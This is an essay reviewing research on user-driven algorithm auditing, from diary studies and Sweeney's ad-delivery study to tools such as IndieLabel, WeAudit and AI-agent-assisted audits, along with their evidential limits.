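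The researchers then held four workshops, in which groups of three to five participants chose a diary report and wrote a joint version. In discussion, participants added experience that the original report lacked. In one report, a user complained that searching for a "person with disability" returned mainly wheelchairs and canes. When a group discussed this report, one participant recalled how a family had searched online for information before their child was diagnosed with autism. This gave the group a concrete idea of whom such results might mislead.

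Groups also questioned the evidence. In one workshop, a participant wondered whether pictures of earrings on white women came from a shop's advertisement, in which case Google's search ranking might not be the cause. Another group discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos aimed at men, and asked about the reporter's age, gender, search history and advertising settings. The group couldn't find out, because the reports were anonymous. It thought of these questions only while filling in the researchers' report form, so the form helped prompt them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that groups judged more accurately than individuals.

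No applicant described themselves as "very conservative". The study had about half as many men as women, even though the researchers invited every man who applied. They suspect the subject appealed less to people it did not affect personally. If people's experience guides what they search for, a sample like this will leave some kinds of harm unexamined. User-driven audits may also miss people who never use the system that affects them. For instance, a family usually can't see what a child-welfare agency's software recommends about them, though the agency's staff can.

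### What one example can prove

Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that individual trial and error misses harms that appear only as a statistical pattern. Shen and colleagues answer this by distinguishing instance-based from comparison-based findings. An instance-based finding needs only one harmful output. For example, in 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of Black friends as "gorillas". Nobody needed to work out how often this happened, or whether it happened less to white people, because the app should never apply that label to a person.

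A finding based on comparison needs many outputs. Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. The company behind it, Instant Checkmate, sold access to public records and had no arrest record for her. Searches for a few people called Kristen or Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the company, or none, even when its database contained an arrest. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney treated these hand-picked examples as grounds for suspicion and then tested whether the pattern held.

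Sweeney took first names that earlier research had linked to Black or white babies and found 2,184 full names of real people who had them. She searched for each name on Google.com and Reuters.com, clearing the browser's history between searches. On Reuters.com, 60% of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-identifying names. On Google.com, the shares of ads suggesting an arrest were 92% and 80%, respectively. Both gaps were very unlikely to be due to chance.

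Some individual names went against the overall pattern. On Reuters.com, 81% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for people called Dustin, a white-identifying name, mentioned an arrest, while 75% of those for people called Imani, a Black-identifying name, did not. A user who tried only these two names would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Even Sweeney's large sample could not establish the cause. Instant Checkmate maintained that it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name, and the searches could not show how Google's system chose between the versions.

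So the distinction resolves the 2014 objection only for harms that are unacceptable in a single case. The claim that Twitter favoured white faces was comparison-based, because a narrow preview of a wide picture has to leave someone out. A platform's display also affects how easily users can spot a possible pattern. Google Images shows many pictures on one screen, whereas a Twitter preview shows one crop at a time.

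### Attention without proof

Yelp's filter decides which reviews count towards a business's rating. From about 2011, small business owners complained that after they turned down a call from Yelp's sales staff, their good reviews disappeared behind the filter and bad ones took their place. They compared experiences on Yelp's discussion forum and watched what happened to reviews after sales calls. Some reviewers posted new reviews to see whether they would stay visible. Others suggested that the filter might instead be hiding reviews that looked fake, for example because the reviewer had no profile picture and few friends.

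The complaints attracted a lot of attention. Shen and colleagues write of almost 700 lawsuits against Yelp, but this seems to be a mistake. The article they cite, MuckRock's *Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp*, is about complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. BuzzFeed likewise reported nearly 700 FTC complaints and, separately, several class-action lawsuits. Yelp successfully defended several suits, and according to MarTech's *FTC Discloses Small Business Complaints Against Yelp*, nobody had proved the claims of extortion. In January 2015, Yelp announced that the FTC had dropped its inquiry (Snyder, 2015, *Yelp says FTC has dropped inquiry into its reviews*).

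The owners were badly placed to test their claim. A filter that hides many reviews will, by coincidence, hide some good ones soon after a sales call, and the owners this happens to have the most reason to post on a forum. A fair test would follow similar businesses that did and did not buy advertising and compare how many of their good reviews disappeared. Without that comparison, the complaints don't show whether the bias exists.

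In the Booking.com case, by contrast, users and researchers established that the scoring raised low ratings, but the case got little publicity. Shen and colleagues suggest that business owners on Yelp attracted more attention because their livelihoods were at stake and they had a forum where they could organise. That is plausible, but it means that public interest in a user-driven audit is a poor guide to whether its claim is true.

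### Where everyday auditing ends

Sweeney's study and Gender Shades are both among the 15 cases of everyday auditing that Shen and colleagues collected. Gender Shades began after face-analysis software failed to detect Joy Buolamwini's face unless she wore a white mask. Both women came across a problem as users and then investigated it with expert methods, which suggests that user discovery may be the first stage of an expert audit rather than an alternative to one. In nine of the 15 cases, Shen and colleagues describe whoever started the audit as researchers, programmers, engineers or technology entrepreneurs. They acknowledge that everyday auditors can have technical expertise, but including so many who do makes the list weaker evidence of what people without it can do. The list also probably leaves out many attempts that nobody noticed, because Shen and colleagues found their cases through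 the news and social media.

The objection doesn't apply to every case. The Google Photos finding needed no statistical follow-up, and the Booking.com guests worked out the minimum score by themselves. In 2019 a group of YouTubers, with no outside researcher directing them, collected keywords and checked one another's results to show that the platform was denying advertising income to LGBTQ+ videos.

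Shen and colleagues could draw a clearer boundary by applying their own definition, which requires users to investigate through their ordinary use of a system. Buolamwini's trouble with the face software and Sweeney's search for her own name meet that requirement, but the larger tests each later ran do not.

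## Joining users, experts and AI agents in one audit

An audit needs people to choose the question, gather evidence, check it and act on what they find. In an expert audit, one team usually does everything except act on the result. When users audit a system spontaneously, nobody assigns these jobs, and some may not get done. Companies and researchers, including Eslami, have tried several ways of dividing the jobs among users, experts and, most recently, AI agents.

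### Who does what in a spontaneous audit

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), by Li, Kingsley and colleagues including Eslami, examined 17,984 tweets from four audits. Two were the Twitter cropping case and ImageNet Roulette. The third concerned Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as 18th-century European paintings and often made people of colour look white. The fourth concerned the Apple Card, a credit card that some married couples said gave husbands much higher limits than wives.

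The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles, then trained a classifier, with an accuracy of 88%, to label the rest. These are the percentages of tweets in each role:

| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Offered evidence | 9.7 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 3.7 |
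| Passed on information | 4.7 | 30.6 | 17.6 | 85.1 |
| Put the case in a wider context | 8.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Reacted emotionally | 69.2 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

Few people proposed explanations or tests in any of the cases. The high share of evidence for Portrait AI is misleading, because many users were just sharing their portraits, not trying to audit anything. At most 14% of participants in any case posted more than once. Each case was spread across hundreds or thousands of separate conversations, so people could report the same problem without knowing about each other, and nobody could easily see all the evidence together.

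Li and colleagues argue that short, emotional tweets still help because they draw the attention of journalists and authorities. In the Apple Card case, New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later, it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women, though a writer for TechCrunch criticised its methods. Li and colleagues also suggest that a clear pattern emerges from many such tweets. But as with the Yelp complaints, the people who felt wronged had the most reason to post, so even thousands of tweets would not show how the card treated women in general.

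### What companies wanted from users

Twitter made an early attempt to organise this work in 2021 with a "bias bounty", a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. It published its image-cropping code and invited people to look for harms. Entrants found several problems besides the racial bias that users had already reported. They decided what to look for and gathered the evidence, but Twitter had chosen the system and controlled any changes to it.

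For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who build, test or repair AI systems at nine technology companies. Eslami and Kenneth Holstein contributed equally to the paper. All 12 interviewees had already tried involving users in audits, so the sample probably leaves out the most sceptical companies.

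Many practitioners had used software that calculates fairness scores, but found that a score did not explain why an output offended someone. Users could explain this, and could notice problems the company's staff would miss. Some practitioners also used complaints in users' own words to persuade colleagues who had ignored graphs.

Teams struggled to find suitable users. One image-search team tried to list the combinations of identities it should recruit and ended up with far too many. A US company with few Asian employees wanted people from Japan and Korea to judge how its software labelled the sea between the two countries, but it lacked the contacts to recruit them. Teams also struggled to decide how much guidance to give. Without guidance, users misunderstood the task or left out important details. But if a team asked, for example, whether an output was biased against women, it told users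 what to look for and could reproduce its own blind spots.

Interpreting the reports was another problem. In ordinary crowd work, a company may discard answers from someone who always disagrees with the rest, but in an audit that person may be the only one who belongs to the group an output insults. Managers still wanted numbers. When one practitioner offered them "a complex story" instead of the percentage of dissatisfied users, a product manager called this distracting and counterproductive. The manager had some reason to object, since a lone complaint can also be a misunderstanding, and neither a majority vote nor a single quotation can establish whether it is.

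### From twenty ratings to a pattern

Michelle Lam and colleagues presented IndieLabel in 2022. It lets one person check an objection against a whole dataset. They used it to audit Perspective API, software that scores how toxic a text is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* use these scores to moderate content.

According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, an IndieLabel user first rates about 20 examples on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The examples cover the full range, with extra ones near the boundary between toxic and acceptable. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a model to predict how this user would rate the rest of the dataset. The user then chooses a topic or enters keywords, and IndieLabel shows where Perspective's scores agree or disagree with the predicted ratings. The user can read the examples and send some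 to the developer with an explanation.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that experts had already reported, as well as new ones, such as Perspective being too quick to flag text that discussed sexual assault or used slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. They did not always agree. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it banned altogether.

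In this audit, the user chooses the question and the standard, and software uses the user's judgements to predict how they would rate far more examples than one person could. The resulting pattern is only as reliable as those predictions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes or opinions. It is likely to work worst for someone whose views few others share, and an audit may especially need that person's views. The user may catch these mistakes by reading the examples before reporting them.

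### WeAudit

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to organise the whole audit process, from a user's first suspicion to a report a company could use. Eslami, Holstein and Jason Hong contributed equally as the last three authors. The team began by observing 11 users and interviewing seven practitioners. Users often sensed that something was wrong with a picture but struggled to explain what. Practitioners wanted to know what a user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom.

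The WeAudit process has six activities in two loops. In the Investigate loop, users explore prompts, inspect the results, reflect on them in light of their own experience, and report possible harms. In the Deliberate loop, users discuss the reports and other people verify them. Reflecting and reporting belong to both loops because they give other users something to discuss. A discussion may prompt someone to investigate further.

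The researchers built a website where users could audit Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Its main screen shows the results of two prompts side by side. A history panel keeps earlier results, and users can browse 50 examples from expert audits or see which topics other users have neglected. The report form asks for the observation, the harm, the people affected and what a corrected output would look like. Users can also tick a box if the harm concerns their own identity. Reports go to a shared forum, which helps gather the kind of evidence that Li and colleagues saw scattered across Twitter.

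In the main study, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion, then could use the forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Every student used the tool, so the study can't show how many of these problems they would have found without it.

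Comparing two sets of pictures side by side may not provide enough evidence for a finding. One student's comment mentions six pictures for a prompt. If the model draws men and women equally often for two prompts, the number of men in two sets of six will still differ by three or more about 15% of the time. The students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they submitted, and in five such comparisons there is about a 55% chance of at least one gap that large. An expert could check a suspected pattern by generating several hundred more pictures from the same prompts.

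In the WeAudit study, 84 paid crowd workers verified reports by judging whether each one was clear and whether they could understand why its author found the output harmful. On average, 80.35% said they could. This step is useful for finding unclear reports, but it does not show whether a reported pattern arose by chance, since a verifier can understand the report either way. In a few cases, the researchers all understood the harm but most verifiers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote those reports belonged to groups with few members among the verifiers. In 2023, practitioners had described the same difficulty with majority votes.

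People could explain such disagreements in the forum. Seventeen students posted 62 comments on 43 reports. One student challenged a report about pictures of angry people by pointing out that the men and women had very similar expressions. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports, and some said they preferred discussing to searching.

Help from experts had mixed effects. Students who viewed more expert examples reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but they often submitted close variations on those examples. After viewing an example about "professional hairstyles", one student reported on "professional head-shots". Race and gender accounted for about 69% of the labels students gave to affected groups, even though the website pointed out neglected topics.

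The researchers then showed the reports to ten practitioners, three of whom they had interviewed earlier. All ten said the reports would help them understand and reduce harms. Several valued the explanations of who was affected, and one liked the identity box because it made a report more credible without requiring detailed personal data. The practitioners did not use the reports to fix a product, so the study does not show whether WeAudit leads to better systems.

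### AI agents as assistants

In September 2026, Park and colleagues described a version of this process in which AI agents do some of the work. Eslami was the last author, and three of the eight authors worked at eBay. The audited system was a shopping assistant that the team had built. One agent suggested tests, another read the conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. Human auditors could change or reject what these agents produced. A fourth agent grouped the finished reports for practitioners.

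The team tested the first three agents with 71 students, most of whom had no experience of this kind of testing. Each student spent 12 minutes auditing with the agents and 12 minutes without them, in an order that varied between students. On average, 4.0% of a student's tests produced a failure without the agents, compared with 14.2% with them. Thirty students did better with the agents and six did worse. The other 35, about half the group, found no failures either way.

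Students also tried more kinds of test with the agents' help, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.5 without it. But the group had covered every kind of test and failure even without help, so the agents mainly spread known approaches to more people. Some students said the suggestions gave them a place to start, while others said they began to imitate the suggestions.

The higher success rate is hard to interpret because the students themselves decided whether a test had succeeded, and in the assisted condition they could see the agent's assessment as they decided. They may have found more failures, or they may have become more willing to call something a failure. The same problem affects the tests students wrote themselves, 12.9% of which succeeded in the assisted condition compared with 4.4% in the unassisted one. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing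 which condition each came from.

Students rejected many of the failures the agent flagged but were much less critical of the details. The agent flagged failures in 275 of 310 tests, but students counted only 51 tests as successful, so they must have discounted at least 224 of the flags. Yet their category of failure matched the agent's in 96% of the flagged tests, and they submitted 150 of 160 draft reports without edits. One student admitted to not spending much time thinking when working with the AI. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but more reliable drafts would also give people less reason to check them.

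Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know what the auditors had tested, including tests that found nothing. They also wanted enough detail to rerun a test that had found a failure and check whether a repair had fixed it. That detail would let experts turn a user's discovery into a test for each new version. The practitioners wanted to check the auditing agents too, since a fall in reported failures could mean the product had improved or an agent had become worse at finding them.

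### What taking part costs users

WeAudit users tried an average of five sets of prompts per report, including unsuccessful searches that a payment per report would not cover. Some students who tried many prompts but reported little produced insights that practitioners found especially valuable. Paying for time would be fairer to these students, but one practitioner worried that people might only pretend to explore.

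Searching for harmful outputs can also be distressing. Deng and colleagues (2023) compare auditors to content moderators, who can suffer lasting psychological harm from what they see. People from marginalised groups may be best at recognising certain harms, but they are also more likely to be targets of them. The WeAudit researchers tested their tool with students partly to avoid burdening these groups with an early experiment whose benefits were uncertain. As a result, they learned less about how the tool would work for these groups. AI agents can save auditors from inventing upsetting scenarios, though someone still has to read the results.

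Users who do this work have little control over how companies respond. One practitioner in the 2023 interviews said that a company's response depended on users' "yelling power", and that its business team would put a complaint from researchers at a major institution ahead of one from a single community-college user. Several reviewers of WeAudit said they would use expressions of surprise on the forum to decide what to repair first. One reasoned that surprising outputs would attract attention on social media. Setting priorities this way favours harms that surprise many people over those that a small group already knows well.

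Companies can also limit which questions an audit covers. A practitioner in 2023 pointed out that developers who lead an audit look for mistakes in a product, whereas users might conclude that the product should not exist. Some practitioners therefore saw value in letting users set the agenda, but they also feared bad publicity. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from security research, under which auditors give the company a fixed period to repair a fault and may publish it if the company does nothing.

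Audits can also take place without the company's involvement. Hacohen (2023) argues in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* that audits led or assisted by users are more impartial because they do not rely on information from the platform, and that they can be used to check what the platform reports about itself. Outsiders could run IndieLabel this way if they obtained a suitable dataset, but they would still need public pressure or a regulator to get anything changed.

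### Harms that develop over time

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, objects that all these methods may miss harms caused by personalization. A chatbot that remembers its user can behave differently after months of conversation than it does in a test. Audits that simulate users, such as sock-puppet audits, usually start without this history. Cha argues that they also tend to assume that everyone in a demographic group finds the same things harmful and that a person's judgement stays the same. For example, someone might at first enjoy food recommendations based on their culture but later find them stereotyped.

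Cha extends the criticism to existing user audits, including WeAudit. These audits collect people's views at particular moments and pass them to developers, but do little to protect a user during the conversation in which the harm occurs. Cha does not expect better personalisation to solve the problem either, because people whose views differ from a system's defaults would have to correct it more often and might have to reveal more about themselves. The paper proposes letting users mark a response as harmful when they receive it and change how the system treats them from then on. Users could also adopt, edit or reject descriptions of harm written by others.

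This argument doesn't include measurements of how many harms current audits miss, but it identifies a real gap in the tools. IndieLabel models one person's judgements, so it avoids treating a group as uniform, and WeAudit's forum preserves disagreements. Neither follows a user's relationship with a system over time. Park and colleagues added longer conversations after their study with students, but an auditor playing an invented shopper still lacks a real customer's history. The two-week diaries that DeVos and colleagues collected in 2022 came closer, since many entries described people's everyday use. Four of the practitioners interviewed in 2023 had also built ways to report harm from inside a product, but these sent feedback to the company and did not necessarily change what the user saw next.

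Personalisation also makes it harder to give practitioners the repeatable tests they asked for. If a harmful answer depends on months of earlier conversations, repeating the test may require a copy of that history. The user would then have to share private information to prove the harm occurred.
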